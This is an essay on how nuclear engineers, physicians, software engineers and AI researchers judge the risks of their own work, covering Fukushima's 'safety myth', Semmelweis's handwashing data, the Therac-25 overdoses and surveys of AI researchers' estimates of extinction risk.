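Companies now quote much smaller numbers for new designs. The French firm Areva put the chance of core damage in its EPR reactor at 7.08 in ten million per year, and the American firm Westinghouse put the chance for its AP1000 at 5.09 in ten million. A former chairman of the Indian Atomic Energy Commission said the chance of an accident in India was "1-in-infinity". Raju doubts that the industry believes such figures, because suppliers still worry about who would pay for an accident. But a company could sensibly refuse unlimited liability for even a very unlikely disaster that would bankrupt it.

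Claims of perfect safety can make a plant more dangerous. The Japanese parliament's independent inquiry into Fukushima, which reported in 2012, described a "safety myth" that operators and regulators had built up over decades by assuring the public that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Proposals to strengthen a plant then became awkward, because they seemed to admit that it was unsafe. The inquiry reported that regulators had told operators they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and had then asked them to supply the justification.

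The inquiry worked backwards from a disaster, which makes neglected warnings easy to find. Still, its account explains how an engineer at such a company could know about a weakness, judge it correctly and have no acceptable way to say so, which a survey of beliefs would miss. Better training in risk assessment would not have helped that engineer much, but a public promise to keep improving the plants might have.

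The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Not all of them were hawks when they arrived, and many thought seriously about the ethics of the work. As they trained, they learned to treat the bomb as a technical problem. The high point was a nuclear test, when a scientist predicted how a device would behave and then watched it do so. Gusterson argues that these tests turned a source of terror into evidence of human mastery and made the scientists more confident that people could control nuclear weapons in general.

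The weapons scientists Gusterson observed had some grounds for confidence, since they could predict an explosion. But a successful test is no evidence about whether governments will avoid a war. Reactor engineers may make a similar leap when a plant runs smoothly for years. That record shows they have mastered ordinary operation, but it is little evidence of how the plant would withstand a tsunami. Gusterson studied only one laboratory, though, and the scientists may have been calm partly because calmer people were more likely to work there.

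### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear engineers often argue that people should compare reactors with other ways of making electricity. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). Its estimates are about 24.6 for coal, 18.4 for oil, 2.8 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear power and 0.02 for solar power.

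The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the Fukushima evacuation and its aftermath, spread over roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours. The Chernobyl number is disputable because nobody can identify most of the cancers that small doses of radiation cause. A World Health Organization estimate of up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour. Even 60,000 Chernobyl deaths would raise it to 0.64, less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

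Engineers are right that nuclear power is much safer than coal, oil and gas, and public fear of it has probably caused deaths wherever that fear kept coal plants open. But engineers can be right about this and still underestimate the chance of a core meltdown by a factor of several.

Nuclear power's advantage over fossil fuels is smaller in money than in deaths, because a few accidents account for most of the cost. Fukushima caused nearly 60 percent of the damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), although costly accidents per reactor have become rarer since the 1970s. Wheatley and colleagues assume one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years at an average cost of $100 billion. That is $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which they judge to be several times less than the comparable cost of fossil fuels. At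 the historical rate of five melts in 15,000 reactor-years, the cost would be about 0.33 cents per kilowatt-hour, and much of that advantage would disappear.

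## How do physicians judge the harm that medicine does?

Nuclear engineers have only a handful of core melts to learn from. Medical harm is far more common, so researchers can compare doctors' beliefs about it with the records. The most famous dispute over those records began in Vienna in 1847.

### Semmelweis and the two clinics

The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives and their pupils. The day a woman arrived decided which clinic admitted her, so the two groups of patients were probably much alike. In 1846, childbed fever, an infection that could be fatal within days of giving birth, killed 11.4 percent of patients in the doctors' clinic and 2.8 percent in the midwives'.

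Ignaz Semmelweis, a young Hungarian doctor in the first clinic, found a likely reason when a colleague died after a cut to the finger during an autopsy. The colleague's body showed the same changes as the bodies of the dead mothers. Doctors and students often came to the ward from dissecting corpses, but midwives did not, so Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying decaying matter on their hands. In mid-May 1847 he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The table shows the percentage of patients who died, based on figures he later published.

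| | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1848 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1849–1853 (Semmelweis left in March 1849) | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1854 | 9.1 | 6.2 |

Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the first clinic, attributed the fall in deaths to natural variation. That was a reasonable view when a supporter of Semmelweis published the first results in December 1847. The clinic had lost a smaller share of its patients in each of the first three months of that year, before chlorine washing began, than in any month from September to November, when staff were using it. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, argue that these early figures hurt Semmelweis's case. Semmelweis did not know at first that living patients could also be a source of infection.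 In October staff began their rounds with a woman who had an infected cancer, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her caught the fever. He then made staff wash between patients as well.

Natural variation explains the 1848 results much less well. It may account for part of the fall, because the rate in the midwives' clinic also halved between 1846 and 1848 without any chlorine, but the rate in the doctors' clinic fell ninefold. Even so, after a Strasbourg obstetrician published the 1848 figures, an editorial in a Paris medical journal objected that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance". Kadar and Croft (2020) translate both documents in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* and conclude that this objection was the main reason for the rejection.

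The staff of Carl Braun, Semmelweis's successor in Vienna, almost certainly kept washing their hands, contrary to the popular story that doctors stopped and the deaths returned. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) examined Braun's records and found that 66 more women died between April 1849 and December 1853 than would have died at Semmelweis's rate. If the rate had gone back to its 1846 level, the excess would have been about 2,200. The popular story also says that doctors rejected Semmelweis because he had accused them of killing their patients, and *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* (Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, 2025) still offers this as one possible reason.

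Their count stops just before 1854, when deaths rose sharply. Lynøe and colleagues take the rise as a sign that doctors had become half-hearted about washing their hands. But deaths in the midwives' clinic more than tripled that year too, so careless doctors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Braun rejected Semmelweis's theory but kept the precaution. He listed 30 causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th, yet insisted that no student who had touched a corpse should examine a patient on the same day. Semmelweis's claim that decaying matter was the only cause made little sense to most doctors of the time, who thought of a disease as a set of symptoms that many things could produce. Jadraque and Carter think that this claim, together with a faculty feud in which younger rivals used Semmelweis's success against Klein, explains most of the hostility. The philosopher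 Dana Tulodziecki, in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, disputes the usual picture of Semmelweis as an excellent reasoner, though Kadar and Croft reply that this criticism misdescribes his theory.

Wounded pride may also have played a part. A doctor who accepted Semmelweis's theory had to accept having killed patients, as Semmelweis himself did when he wrote that only God knew how many women had died early because of him. But his critics had other reasons to reject the theory, some of them good, so the case is weak evidence of identity-protective cognition.

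### Clean hands, by self-report

Doctors now agree that unwashed hands spread infection, but they misjudge how often they clean their own. *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?* (2022) compares the hand hygiene that staff in the surgical clinics of six German hospitals reported with what observers saw on ward rounds. Doctors and nurses reported similar compliance rates, mostly above 80 percent, but observers generally saw nurses comply more often.

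Doctors' reports of their own hand cleaning differed most from what observers saw for the moment before an aseptic task, such as inserting a catheter, when germs on the hands can pass straight into the patient's body. Reported compliance was 62 percentage points higher than observed compliance, so observers saw doctors clean their hands on at most 38 percent of these occasions.

The gap between claimed and observed compliance was generally largest where observed compliance was lowest. This is partly arithmetic, because people who claim roughly the same high figure for every task will overstate most on the task they do worst. After the researchers adjusted for this, the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

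In *Comparison of Perceived and Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2018), a smaller study in regions where the MERS coronavirus was circulating, observers recorded 27 percent compliance among doctors and 29 percent among nurses, although the staff generally believed that they complied. Compliance was lowest before touching a patient. Self-protection may explain some of this pattern, since cleaning one's hands beforehand protects the patient, while cleaning them afterwards also protects the doctor.

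These errors needn't involve dishonesty, since people remember washing their hands better than they remember not thinking of it. Something similar may happen with admitting mistakes. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital* (2017), half of 276 Malaysian doctors thought they told patients about errors. When the researchers described four specific errors, only 10 percent met the study's strict standard for disclosing them overall, though about half would have disclosed an insulin overdose.

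### Guessing benefits and harms

Doctors also have to estimate how often treatments help and harm patients. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2017), in *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, reviewed 48 studies of 13,011 clinicians, most of them physicians. In the studies that compared clinicians' estimates with a correct answer, most participants gave the correct estimate for only 3 of 28 benefits and 9 of 69 harms.

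The errors leaned towards optimism. Of the 58 harms for which researchers had recorded the direction of error, a majority of participants underestimated 20 and overestimated 3. Of the 22 such benefits, a majority overestimated 7 and underestimated 2. For the rest, more than half of each list, no majority erred in the same direction. "Doctors underestimate harm" is therefore too strong a summary, but a split of 20 to 3 would be very unlikely if errors went either way at random.

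Much of the evidence is about a few kinds of harm. Twenty of the 48 studies were about medical imaging. Powerful Patients' *How to Weigh Up the Benefits and Risks of Treatment* says that doctors of all types were unaware of the radiation risk of imaging. Doctors get almost no feedback on that risk, because a cancer may appear decades after a scan and nobody can tell whether the scan caused it. Obstetricians and neurologists also underestimated the risk of birth defects from epilepsy drugs.

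Self-interest might explain some of this optimism, since doctors earn money and respect from treating people. But patients also generally overestimate benefits and underestimate harms, according to an earlier review by Hoffmann and Del Mar described in PSNet's *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests* (2017). Patients may have learned this optimism from their doctors, or both groups may hope that treatment works.

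British general practitioners (GPs) were an exception. In *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* (2020), they overestimated both the benefits and the harms. The researchers suggest that GPs see more side effects because they follow the same patients for years. If so, they resemble the toxicologists who worried about nanomaterials because their work showed them damaged cells. Another possible explanation is that many long-term treatments have only a small effect on any one patient, and people overestimate small chances of any kind, as the insurance underwriters did with causes of death.

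### How many patients die of errors?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, reported that medical errors killed at least 44,000 people in the United States each year and perhaps as many as 98,000. Three years later Robert Blendon, a health-policy researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues asked 831 physicians and 1,207 members of the public how many Americans died in hospitals each year from preventable errors. Kaiser Family Foundation's *Medical Errors* (2002) gives the full results, and the table shows the percentage who chose each answer.

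| Deaths a year | Physicians | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 46 | 36 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 500,000 or more | 1 | 4 |
| No answer or don't know | 1 | 9 |

Most people in both groups chose 5,000 or fewer, far below the institute's estimate. Only 5 percent of physicians and 6 percent of the public named medical errors among the two main problems in health care. Yet 29 percent of the physicians had seen an error seriously harm a patient in the past year.

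Physicians and the public disagreed much more about remedies. Among the public, 71 percent thought that requiring hospitals to report serious errors to a state agency would be very effective, compared with 23 percent of physicians. Fifty percent of the public and 3 percent of physicians thought the same of suspending the licences of people who make errors. Self-interest doesn't explain the whole gap. Physicians had an obvious reason to dislike both measures, but they were also less enthusiastic than the public about giving doctors more time with patients (46 against 78 percent), which would have suited them.

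Self-interest also does little to explain why only 23 percent of physicians expected computerized ordering of drugs and tests to be very effective. According to AAFP, the American family doctors' association, Blendon called their doubts "absolutely staggering" because computers had cut medication errors in hospitals by more than 80 percent.

Doctors sometimes worry more than patients about the safety of care. In *Patients' and doctors' views and experiences of the patient safety trajectory of breast cancer care* (2022), 41 percent of 116 doctors thought that safety had got worse over five years, compared with 13 percent of 184 patients. Most of the patients had first been diagnosed within the past four years, so they were badly placed to judge a five-year trend.

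### What counts as preventable?

The physicians who chose 5,000 may not have been as wrong as they look. The survey offered nothing between 5,000 and 50,000, so someone who believed the true figure was 20,000 would probably have picked 5,000, the nearer option. When the researchers asked how many of these deaths could realistically have been prevented, only 8 percent of physicians said all of them, and 41 percent said half. A death can involve a preventable error and still be unavoidable, as when a doctor gives the wrong drug to a patient who would have died that week anyway. Halving the institute's lower figure gives 22,000, which is also nearer to 5,000 than to 50,000. The 17 percent of physicians who chose 500 are much harder to defend.

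Trainees also disagree about whether errors are preventable. *Patient Safety in the Eyes of Aspiring Healthcare Professionals* reviews studies of their attitudes. In two of these studies, 50 to 61 percent agreed that most clinical errors are preventable, and in five others, 37 to 72 percent called mistakes inevitable. Both views can be correct, because a hospital might have been able to prevent each error it made and still be certain to make more.

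Estimates of deaths from error can also be much too high. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University estimated that errors killed more than 250,000 people a year in the United States, which would have made error the country's third leading cause of death. About 700,000 people a year were dying in American hospitals at the time, so errors would have had to cause more than a third of those deaths.

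Even a low error rate among reviewers can greatly inflate estimates of preventable deaths, because most deaths are not preventable. Suppose 1,000 patients die in a hospital and better care would have saved 20 of them. If reviewers identify all 20 but wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980, they will report 69 preventable deaths, more than three times the true number.

Reviewers also know that the patient died, and this can change how they see the care. Blendon's team asked physicians about a surgeon who overlooked a note about a drug allergy. In one version the patient got a rash and recovered, and in the other he died. When the patient recovered, 4 percent thought the surgeon should be sued, compared with 55 percent when he died. That makes some legal sense, because lawsuits compensate people for harm. But the share who wanted the surgeon to get further training also rose, from 66 to 78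 percent, though the mistake was the same.

### Drug companies and the bias blind spot

Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors with information, free samples, meals and small gifts. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed doctors in training at one university programme, and 105 of 117 replied. Sixty-one percent said the industry's promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought other physicians were similarly unaffected. The trainees who considered free pens or conference lunches inappropriate had all accepted the gifts they objected to.

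Psychologists call the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself the bias blind spot. The trainees' answers could all be true, because some doctors could be immune while others are not, but they conflict if the trainees meant that the typical colleague is influenced. If 61 of 100 doctors say they are immune and 84 say that the typical doctor in the group is influenced, the 61 and the 84 can't all be right. If the typical doctor is influenced, more than half of the group is, so at most 49 can be immune and at least 12 of the 61 are mistaken.

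Doctors elsewhere say the same about themselves as the trainees did. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* (2016) combines 15 studies, and in all of them physicians tended to believe that representatives could influence their colleagues but not themselves. *Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2011) describes a similar but less consistent pattern among students, who have hardly begun to prescribe.

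A likely reason is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A doctor who wonders whether a free lunch affected a prescription will look inward and find medical reasons for it. The same doctor may know only that a colleague had a free lunch and then wrote a prescription. If so, the wording of the question should matter, and doctors do seem to admit to a particular change more easily than to being influenced. In one of the 15 studies, 77 percent of trainee eye doctors said that they had changed their prescribing because free samples were available.

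In Japan, 54 percent of the public but only 14 percent of physicians thought that information from drug company representatives influenced prescribing, according to *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians* (2023). By contrast, *Physician's perceptions regarding the pharmaceutical industry* (2024) reports that Brazilian physicians split almost evenly on whether representatives' visits influence doctors.

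Influence is not always harmful, since a representative may tell a doctor about a drug that is better. These surveys recorded opinions, not prescriptions, so they can't show how many doctors were influenced or whether any patient was worse off. Doctors would find it hard to tell whether they had been influenced without seeing their own prescribing figures, which some health systems now send out.

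More than two-thirds of Steinman's trainees nevertheless thought it appropriate for a hospital to have rules about dealing with the industry. The bias blind spot may even have increased this support, because doctors who think their colleagues are easily swayed have a reason to support rules they consider unnecessary for themselves.

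## How do software engineers judge the harm their code can do?

When doctors use a machine, they rely on other professions' judgments of its risks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada. Its maker repeatedly told hospitals that such overdoses were impossible. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the cases from court testimony, letters and regulators' files.

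### The Therac-25

The maker was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors. Its machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam. For deeper tumours, it made X-rays by firing a beam with about 100 times the current at a target. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed many of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard was that the stronger beam might reach a patient without the target and filter in place.

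The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action) to guard against radiation overdoses. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software for these checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from code for older machines.

The software contained a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, it worked roughly like this:

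1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, filled in the rest of the prescription and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program began setting its magnets for an X-ray beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom.
3. One part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The part that set the beam looked for corrections only while it set the first magnet, so it missed this one.
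4. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam, and it reached the patient at X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way.

The beam overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed far too small a dose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator pressed a key to continue. Operators did this all the time, because the machine often paused for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported that the machine had about 40 low-dose faults on some days. Operators had learned to ignore the warning, like the engineers who kept seeing burnt O-rings on shuttles that came home safely.

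The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, the same error overdosed a second man, who died within another three weeks.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then found the same error in the older Therac-20. Fuses on his machine blew whenever a new class of students started making mistakes at the keyboard, because the protective circuits were stopping the beam. The code had seemed reliable on the Therac-20 partly because the hardware caught its errors.

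### "Not possible"

After the first accident, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it. The company's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch. It redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the machine was safer by at least "five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

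When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December 1985, the hospital's staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of that figure. They wrote to AECL anyway. In February 1986 its technical support supervisor replied that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. A month later, after the first accident in Tyler, an AECL engineer again said that an overdose was impossible. The Tyler hospital put the machine back into use, and four days later a second patient there received an overdose.

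Lawsuits gave AECL a reason to deny fault, but its engineers may have believed what they said. They ran tests and found nothing. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, worked out with the operator how to trigger the fault, and AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he told them they had to type fast. Still, failing to reproduce a fault justifies saying only that its cause is unknown, and AECL claimed much more. Its claim that there had been no other cases is harder to excuse, since AECL had investigated the Ontario injury itself. Poor internal communication might explain it, because investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, found that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents.

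AECL had also calculated the risk in March 1983, using a fault tree, the method Rasmussen's team had used for reactors. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and justified neither number. If the second figure meant the chance per treatment, and each of the 11 machines gave 30 treatments a working day, the machines together would select the wrong mode about once in 3,000 years. But at Tyler, an error of roughly this kind happened twice in three weeks.

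A second programming error caused the last accident, at Yakima in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero. In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and AECL agreed to add hardware interlocks.

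AECL's later safety analysis did include software, but gave every kind of software fault the same failure rate. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for every way a car can break down. The company was more careful about the design. It hired a consultant to inspect the code and added hardware backups for functions that the inspection could not show to be reliable.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, many engineers still trusted software enough to remove hardware protection. In every software accident Leveson had studied, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. These cases show that a tiny calculated probability is weak reassurance when the analysts have left out the software. We can't tell from them how often such assessments are wrong, because accident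 investigators see only the ones that failed.

### What engineers worry about

The Therac-25 records show what AECL said and did, but little about what the programmer who wrote the code believed. He left the company in 1986, and the parties settled the relevant lawsuit before lawyers could question him.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concern was military use (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). These are mostly worries about software that does what its owner wants. Only a few people mentioned dangerous failures, such as unsafe self-driving cars. The respondents volunteered for a survey about ethical concerns, so the counts can't show how common such concerns are among engineers in general.

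Employers' responses to engineers' concerns depended heavily on how much those concerns threatened their business. One engineer found an error in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several well-publicized crane accidents, so the firm welcomed the warning, investigated and traced the error to mistyped data. On another job, the same engineer objected to rounding off the locations of houses because it could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested flagging houses near the boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

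Some engineers had more success when they presented a moral concern as a practical one. One researcher, who was worried about software that identifies strangers by their faces, argued that the team was too small for such a hard project and persuaded managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others deliberately did poor work, asked for a transfer, resigned or turned down job offers. Resigning sometimes stopped a project, but in one case the company hired someone else.

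Money was a common reason for not acting, especially for people with families to support. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs had even less freedom to quit. Hostile managers discouraged complaints, and so did friendly ones, whom people didn't want to upset. One engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because their objection was to the whole business.

Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to fix them. The evidence comes only from engineers, and their managers might have described some of these disputes differently. But it suggests that an engineer's silence is poor evidence that they see little risk.

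Regret about past work seems fairly common among developers. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Most also said they would ignore a compromising situation at work.

### Is the toolmaker responsible?

Some developers recognize that people use their software to do harm but do not think they are responsible for it. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 members of a project that makes deepfake software, which replaces one person's likeness in a video with another's. The project was open source, meaning that anyone could read, copy and change the code. A 2019 study had found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography made without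 the subject's consent. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses, refused to help with them and banned people for discussing sexual content in its forums. They did not build restrictions into the software, and members gave several reasons:

- The project's licence gave everyone "Freedom 0", the right to use the program for any purpose.
- Anyone could delete a filter or watermark from the code, and people might then move to a copy of the project that had no rules against abuse.
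- Deepfake software was inevitable, because other programs already existed.
- Technology is neutral, so responsibility lies with the user. Ehmke, a critic of this view, calls it the "Tech is Just a Hammer" argument.

The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because a company that runs its software on its own servers can enforce a filter and an open-source project can't. The licence is a weaker excuse, because the leaders chose it. The argument that abuse was inevitable weakens the case for the project as well as the case against it. If abusers could easily use another program, so could the artists and teachers whose work the leaders gave as a reason for publishing theirs. An easier program may also attract people who would not have bothered with a harder one.

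Leveson partly agrees with the neutral-tool view. She writes that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on where people use it, but she concludes that engineers must therefore study the whole system. AECL could do this because it knew what machine its code would control. The deepfake developers could not know all their users, but they knew enough to write rules against the likely abuses. They could therefore foresee the harm about as well as AECL could have, but they lacked control over it.

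### How security became part of the job

Programmers' norms about risk can change, as they have in computer security. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo that made "trustworthy computing" the company's highest priority. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the memo to a series of attacks, including Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". People inside the company also helped persuade Gates. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls explaining security flaws to Gates in a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. Gates e-mailed the following Monday to say he had read it.

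Bill Gates's January 2002 memo told Microsoft programmers to put security ahead of new features. It was the company's third security initiative in a year, but Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it more likely to succeed than the earlier two because it came from the company's top executive. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development that February for security training.

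Microsoft wrote the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of rules for finding security flaws early in a product's development instead of patching them at the end. This made security a routine part of programmers' work, so a product's safety depended less on whether each programmer worried about attacks.

Outsiders were sceptical at first. The Register, which reprinted the memo, complained that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" before Microsoft stopped its e-mail program from launching harmful attachments automatically. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that trust has to be earned and that progress towards it is hard to measure. Ten years later, in Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*, security experts inside and outside the company said that Windows had become harder to break into. These are opinions, some from people with a stake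 in the programme, though the outside experts had less reason to flatter Microsoft.

Attackers probably contributed most to the change, because they kept exposing flaws in public. They search for errors on purpose, whereas an error in the Therac-25 could stay hidden until an operator typed unusually fast. Customers mattered because insecure products threatened Microsoft's sales. Gates later e-mailed millions of customers, partners and employees about the company's progress. Regulators had a smaller part at first. In August 2002, seven months after the memo, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Microsoft over claims about the security of its Passport sign-in service, and required independent checks of the company's security programme every two years.

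Programmers also developed norms for dealing with outsiders who find flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw once the maker has fixed it or an agreed time has passed. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives makers 90 days to issue a fix. Without a deadline, a maker could delay indefinitely. Some companies also pay people to report flaws. Netscape, an early browser company, offered these "bug bounties" in 1995, and Microsoft began its own programme in 2013.

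Therac-25 users formed their own group in 1986, where they shared the faults they had found and complained that the manufacturer, AECL, gave them incomplete information. An AECL representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. The hospitals in Yakima and Tyler might have stopped using their machines sooner if AECL had told them about the earlier injuries.

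The effect of disclosure and bounties on software safety is hard to measure by counting flaws. If reports double after a company starts paying for them, its code may have got worse, or more people may be looking. A better measure would be how long a flaw stays open to attack, or how much attackers have to spend to find a new one.

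## What do AI researchers say about the risks of AI?

Companies can at least count the security flaws that attackers find in their software. Nobody can count human extinctions, so anyone who wants to know what AI researchers think about the worst dangers of their work has to ask them to guess. Two large surveys have done so, and their best-known results seem to conflict. In the first, the median researcher saw a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the second, about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as the thing that most worried them about AI. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.)

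The first result comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the second from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

| | 2023 survey (first) | 2024 survey (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 recent authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers posted online since 2020 |
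| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Share of those invited | 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Typical questions | Probabilities and dates | Agreement with statements, lists of risks, one open question |

O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent of those invited), and the team analysed 4,260 of these. Grace's team surveyed only people who had published at selective AI venues, while O'Donovan's respondents included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

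### Four questions about catastrophe

Grace's team asked AI researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability given to the worst outcome was 5 percent, and the average was 9 percent because some respondents gave much higher figures. Although 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

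Each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question | People answering | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
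| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers are slightly inconsistent. Losing control of AI got the highest figures, but it is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The gap between 47 and 51 percent could be chance, but the loss-of-control question also had the higher median in 2022, when Grace's team put the same two questions to smaller groups. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The jump in the median from 5 to 10 percent exaggerates the difference because people answer in round numbers, so the median moves to 10 once slightly more than half of them say 10 percent or more.

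The first question produced the lowest figures, though it should have produced the highest, since extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. The figures may be lower because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

Wording had a larger effect on dates. Respondents asked for the year by which such machines would have a 50 percent chance of existing gave a combined answer of 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed years gave a combined answer of 34 years away. Respondents also gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116, even though an occupation is essentially a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues say that such effects make the answer to any one question an unreliable guide.

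The median probability that researchers give to extremely bad outcomes has stayed at 5 percent since Grace's first survey in 2016, although the expected date for machines that outdo people at every task has moved from 2061 to 2047. Opinion may have been that stable, or researchers may write 5 percent when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out. The average, however, fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while the expected date moved 13 years closer. AI researchers as a group therefore did not become more fearful as they came to expect powerful AI sooner.

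Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review produced a range of figures:

- In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2 percent to an extremely bad outcome from the same kind of AI.
- In 2022, AI experts in a forecasting study gave a median of 3 percent to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave 0.38 percent.
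- Also in 2022, 36 percent of 327 researchers who study language with computers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan's team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4 percent.

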